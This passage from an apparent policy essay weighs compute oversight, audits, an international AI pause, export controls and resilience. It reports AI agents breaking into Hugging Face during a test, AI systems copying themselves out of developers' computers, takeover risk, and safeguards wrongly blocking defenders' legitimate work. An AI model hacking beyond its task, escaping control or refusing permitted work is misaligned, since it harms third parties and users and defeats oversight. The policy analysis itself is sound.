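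The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) also reports that OpenAI supported both laws. Neither law would have prevented the July attack. Compute oversight would add little to them, because a state that discovered an unknown developer through chip purchase records still could not use these laws to make that developer hire an auditor.

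On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded outside evaluators six days earlier in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

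An evaluator who could read the agents' logs every day might have noticed the message board in May, which no chip inspector could have done. Whether that would have changed anything depends on whom the evaluator could tell and whether anyone outside the company could halt the tests. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can decide both. Compute records could help evaluators by showing whether the company was using a large cluster it had not mentioned.

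The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. They also agree to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

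OpenAI already had monitoring and a security team in July. The outside auditor and the board committee are the more promising parts of the accord, since either might have asked why the warning from May had not reached the right people. Compute oversight would not have answered that question, but it would help the accord by identifying companies that are training large models and have not signed.

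### What self-reporting leaves out

Supporters of compute oversight reply that a regulator relying on developers' own reports cannot find a developer who stays silent, or independently check the reports it receives. Tracking compute and energy gives the regulator a separate source of information, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes, at least while scaling up training remains the main driver of progress.

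Unknown developers are a fairly small problem in the United States today, because a firm that spends $1 billion a year on AI research has investors, employees and landlords, and probably a good deal of press coverage. The problem is larger abroad, and it would grow if training became cheap enough for obscure companies to build dangerous models. The Illinois law could also miss a well-funded start-up with no product, which could train an enormous model and avoid the audit because it had little revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a start-up, but officials would need to see a private company's books. Invoices from a cloud provider would be one way to check them.

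*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats compute use as fairly easy to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree, asking, for example, whether the total should include failed runs or compute used to produce artificial training data. But even a rough figure from an outside supplier is useful to a regulator who would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own account.

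For the biggest developers, though, a rough figure may not be much use. At the utilization assumed in the earlier training example, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would perform about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP a day, or 5.3 × 10^27 in 90 days. An undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 2% of that total. OpenAI could easily attribute that much compute to experiments or customer traffic, and a regulator with only the quarterly bill could not disprove it. To check a company this large, inspectors would need records of individual jobs or the chip snapshots that Shavit proposed, which would mean examining the developer's work, much as an evaluator does.

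### Combining the goals, and choosing between them

In theory, the two goals fit together well. A regulator can use compute records to decide which companies to examine, and examiners can then find out what those companies are doing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a hybrid law as a sensible intermediate step. Under one version, a developer that trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations would be subject to rules covering all its risky activities, including its security and its use of models below that threshold. Making access to cloud compute conditional, as Sastry and colleagues describe, would also give audits more force than a $1 million fine does.

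The two goals compete for people and time. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that technical competence in government will remain scarce even if money is plentiful. Tracing chips mostly takes export investigators, accountants and hardware engineers, while testing models takes machine learning researchers, so the overlap is smaller than it first appears. But both goals need security specialists and people who can tell from a cluster's activity what a developer is training. The work is also slow. METR and Redwood's 91 pages covered one week at one company. Demand for auditors is also growing elsewhere, since California now requires child safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

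California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of their session, which suggests that some of them received little attention. In Congress, the chip bill with the best prospects concerns exports and would do nothing to monitor American developers. OpenAI wants "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, which would regulate developers according to what their models can do. Developers can satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Companies that want a single national rulebook therefore have a reason to accept federal audits, though the Illinois law gives them no such reason to accept a chip register.

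For a legislature that can pass only one bill, incident reporting and audits are probably the better start, because officials already know which companies to regulate and the July attack showed how much those companies can fail to notice. A chip register takes longer to build and would matter more once training becomes cheap enough that nobody can list the developers from memory. If officials waited until then to start one, they would have no records of the chips companies bought in the meantime.

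## The case for an international slowdown, and the case for a national lead

A state audit law applies only to companies within the state's jurisdiction, so a Chinese developer could keep working while its American competitors waited for their auditors. Some people who worry about this want the leading countries to slow down together. Others want the United States and its allies to stay ahead, mainly by denying China the chips it would need to catch up. Both groups want governments to know where AI chips are and to be able to withhold them, so both can support compute oversight, though they disagree about its purpose.

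### The ability to stop

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for stopping AI development. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began moving from technical research toward policy in 2023.

Barnett and Scher start from AI companies' goal of building a system that outperforms human experts in every field that matters. Researchers can't yet inspect the goals such a system would learn in training, or reliably give it better ones. A system with bad goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to act on them, so its developer might find out too late. Barnett and Scher think the research needed to prevent this could take decades, while companies might build the system within years. If both estimates are right, someone has to stop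 the companies from building it until the research is done.

They call this a Halt, meaning a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. Governments don't currently want one, so the main request is for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to impose a Halt if governments later decide they need it. A government could build an Off Switch without believing AI is likely to kill everyone. The same powers would help it deal with terrorists who had stolen a model, or with an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers.

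In an emergency, governments would first shut down the dangerous system. They would then pause AI development for months or years and use that time to set up the inspections and institutions needed for a longer moratorium. Narrow uses of AI, such as tools for medical research, could continue. The moratorium would end once people had good reason to think that development could resume without catastrophe.

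Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others. In a US National Project, the US government takes increasingly direct control of frontier AI and races for a decisive advantage. In a Light-Touch world, private companies continue much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
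|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings favor the Halt partly because Barnett and Scher define it to include the world's agreement to stop, while the National Project has to get through a race before it reaches its goal. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the Halt, but the risk ratings don't seem to count what might happen if governments tried to impose one and failed, for example because one country kept a secret project going while the others stopped.

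Chips are the main physical means of enforcing the plan. Governments would have to find the large clusters, decide which ones matter, and check that nobody was using them for banned work. They would also need to estimate "breakout time", the time a country breaking the agreement would need to build a secret data center, make its own chips or finish a banned model. Suppose inspectors could expect to discover a secret project within four months, and governments needed two more to respond. A breakout time of a year would leave six months to spare, but the agreement would be almost useless if breakout took only five months.

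If only enormous training runs are dangerous, governments can concentrate inspections on a few sites, but they would have to watch far more chips if someone could make an existing model dangerous with a little further training. Barnett and Scher accept that controlling compute may not remain useful. They also want better protection for model weights and secret training methods, and ways of steering experts toward safer work, as the United States did with former Soviet nuclear scientists.

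Past international agreements give only limited reason for optimism. Countries have banned biological weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But Barnett and Scher concede that such technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful to companies and armies before progress has to stop. They also acknowledge that central control of chips could help an authoritarian government, and hope that shared enforcement and equal obligations would prevent this.

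The plan also depends on who is ahead and by how much. If the United States has a large lead, it can pause first, use the time to negotiate, and show that it takes the danger seriously by accepting the sacrifices a pause requires. If the lead is small, the United States and China probably have to stop together. Barnett and Scher call the race for dominance reckless, yet their plan is easier to start if the United States has a large lead.

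### From halting to pacing

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the systems. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

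Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, because it takes the lead if they slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless competitors can check it and punish a breach. Countries have the same problem, and there is no higher court to make them keep their promises.

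The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. A count on 28 July, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind lab.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft. Its phrase "emerging risks" could refer to AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and the right way to attract so many signatories. If so, the letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but little evidence of when they would use it or how far they would go.

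Dario Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

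Amodei's year or two and MIRI's possible decades reflect different views of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. If Amodei is right, a moderate slowdown would achieve much of the available safety. If Barnett and Scher are right, it would mostly postpone the catastrophe. In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small without really arguing for it.

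Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Later that month, however, Trump hosted Xi Jinping, and the White House announced further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In July, MacCarthy (2026) had argued in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that a dialogue could give both countries a way out of an escalating contest. By then, Chinese authorities were telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and American officials were moving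 to keep Chinese models out of government agencies and companies.

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't limit anyone's training runs or give either side the right to inspect the other's data centers.

Opponents doubt that any agreement could do so reliably. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a slowdown inside China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. This objection is stronger for software than for hardware, because satellites can find a data center as large as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia but can't show what researchers are running there. The objection is a good reason not to sign an agreement today, but a poor one for refusing to fund better verification, which is much of what the letter requests.

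### What a lead could buy

Supporters of a national lead argue that the country in front has more choices. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a longer American lead would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. A developer with a one-year lead can spend three months testing a model and still be ahead, while a developer with a two-week lead cannot.

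Across dozens of tests, China's best models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 13 months.

Chinese developers might not be able to keep their pace, though, because they learn so much from American work. Some train their models on the answers of better American ones, a method called "distillation". They also copy methods that American companies have already proven, and benefit from leaked or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States in these ways. If we assume that an American slowdown would cut the Chinese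 pace to three quarters of its present rate, the lead in the example would last 26 months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even without an agreement. Limits on compute or on automated AI research would use up part of the lead. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests might use up none, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them. *America First*, an essay from mtslive, makes a similar case but calls it speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public.

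The American lead in compute also gives the United States some room to slow down. 80,000 Hours puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's, which is four doublings. If this advantage explained the entire 13-to-14-month gap, each doubling would be worth about three and a half months, so giving up half of American compute would shorten the lead by roughly that much. The calculation is crude because it leaves out talent, money and data, but it suggests that a slowdown wouldn't immediately give China the lead.

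Supporters also argue from national security. In early 2025 Amodei argued that a China with millions of chips might catch up in AI and then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses (quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). Anthropic published a longer version of this argument in May 2026, saying that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules. A summary by gu-log (2026) describes a possible American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which could also provide leverage in safety talks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look for independent support.

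Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the value of a lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. A better model doesn't automatically give a country more factories, energy or engineers, and if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States might not be able to control it. Barnett and Scher add that even a successful American project might fail to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, and that rivals might threaten war before the project succeeded.

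Another problem with relying on a national lead for safety is that the leader has to be willing to use it to slow down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". On this view, the lead is a reason to hurry. Anyone who defends a lead as a source of extra time for safety should be able to say how large it must be before the leader starts using that time.

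### Export controls since 2022

The United States has tried to protect its lead mainly by restricting exports. The October 2022 rules covered leading AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits. Phenomenal World (2025), which criticizes the policy, describes its aim as "kneecapping" Chinese AI.

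In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the rest of the market with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses for sales to a wide range of countries and prohibited AI-related exports to countries of concern, including China, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. Industry called such tight restrictions counterproductive, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

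The administration then granted Nvidia and AMD licenses to sell certain weaker chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports that Amodei compared exports of advanced chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

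Supporters of these sales want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and to direct money to Nvidia that might otherwise go to Huawei. But a company with enough older chips can still train a strong model. The 25% charge raises the price of the chips without limiting what the buyer does with them.

Policy tightened again in June 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department hurriedly closed a loophole involving the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but another gap remained at foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The department also used export controls against an American model, sending Anthropic a private letter that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. The company took the model offline within days of its launch. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and also covered Mythos 5, and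 that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

Congress's proposed Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new tracking requirements would make the rules on chips easier to enforce, but neither settles how many chips China should be allowed to buy.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China's shortage of compute is likely to last. Tokenfeed's summary of Anthropic's paper puts Huawei's aggregate compute at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei made more chips, as long as Nvidia's output grew faster.

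Chinese models are much closer to American ones than those figures suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of fewer chips. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities.

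Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. A 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would fill seven clusters like the earlier 20,000-chip example, while the lowest figure would fill half of one. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries' data centers, which a count of smuggled chips would not include.

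Tarun Chhabra, who testified to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, argued that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The present gap is consistent with controls having delayed China by a year, but also with their mattering less because following the leader takes few resources.

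Better protection against theft and distillation might extend the American lead without further restricting China's access to chips. If ChinaTalk is right about how much China gains by following the leader, eliminating those gains would double the lead, though nobody could eliminate them entirely because some come from reading published research.

### Leverage and trust

An international slowdown needs China's agreement, which brings it into conflict with the goal of a national lead. Critics of export controls argue that an agreement requires leverage and trust, and that the United States already had plenty of leverage. China has little reason to think the controls are a step toward mutual restraint, because the Biden administration did not pair them with an offer of a joint pause and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

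In his first essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called for global coordination but insisted that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States, and he backed restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and unauthorized distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a proposal for both countries to slow down while only one of them gets the best chips.

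Barnett and Scher say controls might also push away allies, speed up algorithmic progress by forcing engineers to economize, and encourage China to build its own supply chain. The last effect could damage a later agreement most, because the United States can't withhold chips that China makes for itself or build monitoring features into them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to limit the gap by smuggling chips and stealing American advances while catching up in chip production over about ten years, so American leverage may not last much longer than that.

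Supporters of the controls reply that China would have less reason to negotiate if it could already buy everything it wanted. Controlling supply lets Washington offer access as well as withhold it. They add that if China had nearly caught up, it might prefer to try to take the lead rather than negotiate.

This reply works only if the United States is willing to bargain over export controls. Amodei wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which would rule out the most valuable concession. China might still slow down because it feared its own AI systems, but it would gain no chips by doing so. The H200 decision loosened the controls but gave away leverage, because the United States asked for a share of the revenue in return for better chips, rather than inspections or limits on training.

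A deal that tied chips to inspections would make more sense for both goals. Approved Chinese data centers could buy a limited number of chips if inspectors could check where the chips were and how much computing they did. The United States would then know more about these chips than about smuggled ones. China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, so the number sold would have to be small enough that a breakout would still take longer than the response to it.

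The controls may also affect the risk of war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race makes conflict more likely, including over Taiwan. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, favors denying China technology that threatens American security while keeping much other trade. He thinks Beijing has more to lose from invading Taiwan if China depends economically on the rest of the world.

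### Oversight that serves both goals

Some forms of compute oversight are useful whichever goal a government chooses, while others help one goal at the other's expense.

| Measure | Use in a slowdown | Use in a national lead |
|---|---|---|
| Register and locate AI chips | Shows which clusters an agreement must cover | Shows whether exported chips have gone missing |
| Protect model weights from theft | Limits copies that no agreement could recall | Keeps rivals from taking the best models |
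| Deny chips to China | Slows one country but may discourage it from agreeing | Main tool |
| Limit training at home | Essential | Uses up part of the lead |
| Let foreign inspectors check American clusters | Essential to a deal with equal obligations | Risks exposing secrets |

Locating chips seems the policy most likely to serve both a slowdown and a national lead, but the Chip Security Act's checks would cover only exported chips. An agreement based on them would leave out the five most powerful sites in Epoch AI's ranking, which are all in the United States and are the ones China would most want to monitor. A domestic register would fill this gap, and American investigators could also use it to find missing chips.

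Too much security can also work against a slowdown. Barnett and Scher ask whether tight security around AI projects might do harm by making it harder for other countries to see what those projects are doing. A government that only wants to stay ahead can accept this secrecy, but one that may later want an agreement needs a way to prove what its clusters are doing without giving away its models. It therefore has a reason to fund privacy-preserving verification even while it keeps the export controls.

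## The case for resilience and wide access instead of restriction

Export controls and an international slowdown both depend on limiting who has powerful AI, at least for a while. Some researchers expect the capabilities to spread anyway and would focus on defenses instead. Others want wide access to models and chips because they expect competition and outside scrutiny to do more good than restriction. Neither group prioritizes compute oversight, and both worry about how a government could use it.

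### Defending against capabilities that spread

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defenses in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy only as fast as factories could reorganize around it. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on publishing model weights. Because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, they think a government could maintain these limits only by monitoring more and more people. A country that relied on the limits would also be very vulnerable if someone stole a model's weights.

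Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where an attacker has to act. A criminal who uses AI to write a phishing email, which tricks an employee into giving up a password, asks the model only for things a marketing department might also want. The model can't distinguish the two uses, but a mail filter may catch the email. Making a pathogen requires materials and equipment as well as information, so suppliers can screen orders regardless of which AI model the customer used.

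*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal more exactly as adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Society can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterward. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, governments could agree to prosecute them across borders, and grid operators could use AI to find and patch software flaws. Hospitals could keep backup generators, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid.

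The paper, which Heim co-wrote, presents adaptation as a complement to restriction. It even gives compute reporting a role in adaptation, because a register of large training runs could show where new capabilities are likely to appear. The register would not show which capabilities to expect, so defenders would also need test results.

Heim has treated compute oversight as temporary. Wiblin and Harris (2023), summarizing an interview with him in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, write that once a home computer can train a dangerous model, tracking all that hardware would be impractical and invasive. Heim and his interviewer thought the lasting answer was for governments to keep better AI than criminals have and use it for defense, but they found this more terrifying than reassuring because the systems might fight each other too quickly for people to take part.

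In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains which dangers call for this approach. Governments can track how close developers are to superhuman AI by following the few largest projects, but to stop terrorists from learning to make smallpox, they have to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they could screen DNA orders, expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and help utilities rework their security.

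Toner accepts short delays in releasing models, because they lengthen the buffer. She also thinks chip controls could limit who builds the largest clusters, and that features built into chips might help verify an agreement with China. Her argument is therefore against using compute oversight to keep AI from terrorists indefinitely, and it does little to weaken the case for watching frontier developers.

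People who don't expect slow change can also support stronger defenses. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their premise but argues that the United States must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Where defenses are slow or missing

A defense has to be ready before attackers get the capability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that restriction gains little time. But if they are right, defenders also have only a few months to prepare, and many defenses take longer. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people understood its dangers. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally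 quickly, reached the public about 11 months after researchers published the virus's genome.

If a defense takes 12 months to build and attackers get the capability after four, they have eight months to use it before the defense is ready. A restriction that delays them by another four months halves that period, so even a short delay can be valuable.

Software is the most favorable case for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Patches work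 only once they are installed, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that firms may lack the money and skilled staff to use existing defenses.

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that leading models' hacking abilities already exceeded those of a skilled person. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), they called on financial firms to improve how they fix vulnerabilities and recover from attacks, but introduced no new rules. Banks can probably afford to follow this advice, but a small hospital may need money and outside help.

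The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both resilience and restriction. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which supports relying on alert defenders, but OpenAI's agents had already broken in by then. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that early tests would let developers catch a system that pursued its task by harmful means, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The attack weakens that part of their case, because the agents did their damage during a test.

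Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Screening DNA orders for known dangerous sequences may miss a new design, and it doesn't cover someone who can make DNA themselves. Faster detection and stockpiles would limit an outbreak but not prevent it. Toner suggests investing in drugs that work against many viruses, but nobody can be sure they would work against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

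There is no known reliable defense against an AI system that is more capable than people and works against them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from positions of authority. Those measures work only while people can still understand and overrule the system. Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have no experience dealing with machines smarter than they are.

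The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect partly on politics. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many local organizations to change what they do, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their plan, which relies on a government they describe as bad at coordination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests there is little time to improve, saying that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months".

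### Open weights and public computing

Supporters of wide access mostly want developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic didn't sign but also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories' interests are partly commercial, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Google and Microsoft rent chips out.

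The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack was a recent example. Safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its staff's work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

Open weights also increase competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, which pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The think tank proposes giving developers antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

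Outside scientists need a model's weights to study its internal workings as well as its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have access to the best models, only their researchers can do the deepest safety work. They also fear that one flaw could endanger every product built on the same model, much as worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 shows both the value and the danger of openness. Researchers could demonstrate how cheaply the safeguards could be removed because Meta had published the weights, but for the same reason Meta couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded. A developer could instead give selected researchers private access, but someone would have to choose them.

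Countries without a frontier developer have further reasons to want open weights. A company or ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines, adapt it to local needs and keep its data in the country, without depending on a foreign service staying available. Anthropic was able to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it could not have disabled copies on other people's computers.

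These countries still depend on others for the next model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules that could make future releases less certain for Indian businesses using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The draft's technical thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of compute, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models. China's commerce ministry says the controls are limited and would not cover access to certain AI services over the internet. A country that wants secure access may therefore need to train its own models, alone or with others.

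It would then need chips. At the price in the earlier training example, renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost about $49 million, which is a lot for a university or a poor country's science budget. Public computing programs like those in the United States and Britain could help. But because governments now own so few of the large AI clusters, these programs are more likely to support the study of existing models than to produce rivals to the leading ones.

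Public computing and compute oversight are also compatible. The operator of a public cluster has to decide who gets time on it, and can record how much each user takes. In his 2023 interview, Heim raised the possibility of an international "compute bank", in which a new agency would run data centers around the world and manage access to them. Depending on the agency's rules, the bank could give poorer countries more compute while controlling what anyone trained.

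The strongest argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously for now while being ready to change course. But a government that changes course can restrict only models that haven't been released yet, so checking models before publication makes more sense than relying on correcting mistakes later.

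### What a government could do with compute oversight

Supporters of resilience and of open access both object that restriction gives the state too much power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes government restriction as a greater risk at present than the open models themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A reporting rule passed by Congress would do the first two in a mild form. The 2023 reporting rule also did the third, because the president imposed it by executive order.

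Kapoor and Narayanan worry most that if chip controls can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government that insists on trying will move on to licensing models and banning open weights. They recall that the US government once controlled exports of encryption software, sought access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The comparison fits a ban on publishing weights better than it fits a chip register, because encryption software and weights are both information that people can copy. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who proposes a register whether they would also support banning open weights.

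Monitoring can cause harm even if officials never stop a training run. Because people do so much on computers, records of what they compute could reveal private matters as well as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly withhold how much compute they used for a model, and that only a few employees may know some of the details regulators want. If those details leaked, rivals could work out what it would cost to copy the model, which might speed up the race that the rules were meant to slow.

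Government control creates different dangers. Officials who can refuse or stop a training run could use that power to punish a company that criticized them or favor one run by their friends. Even the threat of a shutdown might be enough to change what a chatbot tells millions of people about the government. Large firms could also capture the regulator and shape the licensing rules to favor themselves over challengers.

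Five companies already own most compute, so leaving it unregulated would not disperse this power. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that existing compute providers were using their position for political ends, but the providers could do so later. The choice is partly between leaving power with companies that face few checks and giving it to a state that faces whatever checks the law provides.

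### Which safeguards meet which harms

Supporters of compute oversight can offer several safeguards, but none addresses every harm. The ratings below are rough judgments of how much each safeguard would reduce each harm.

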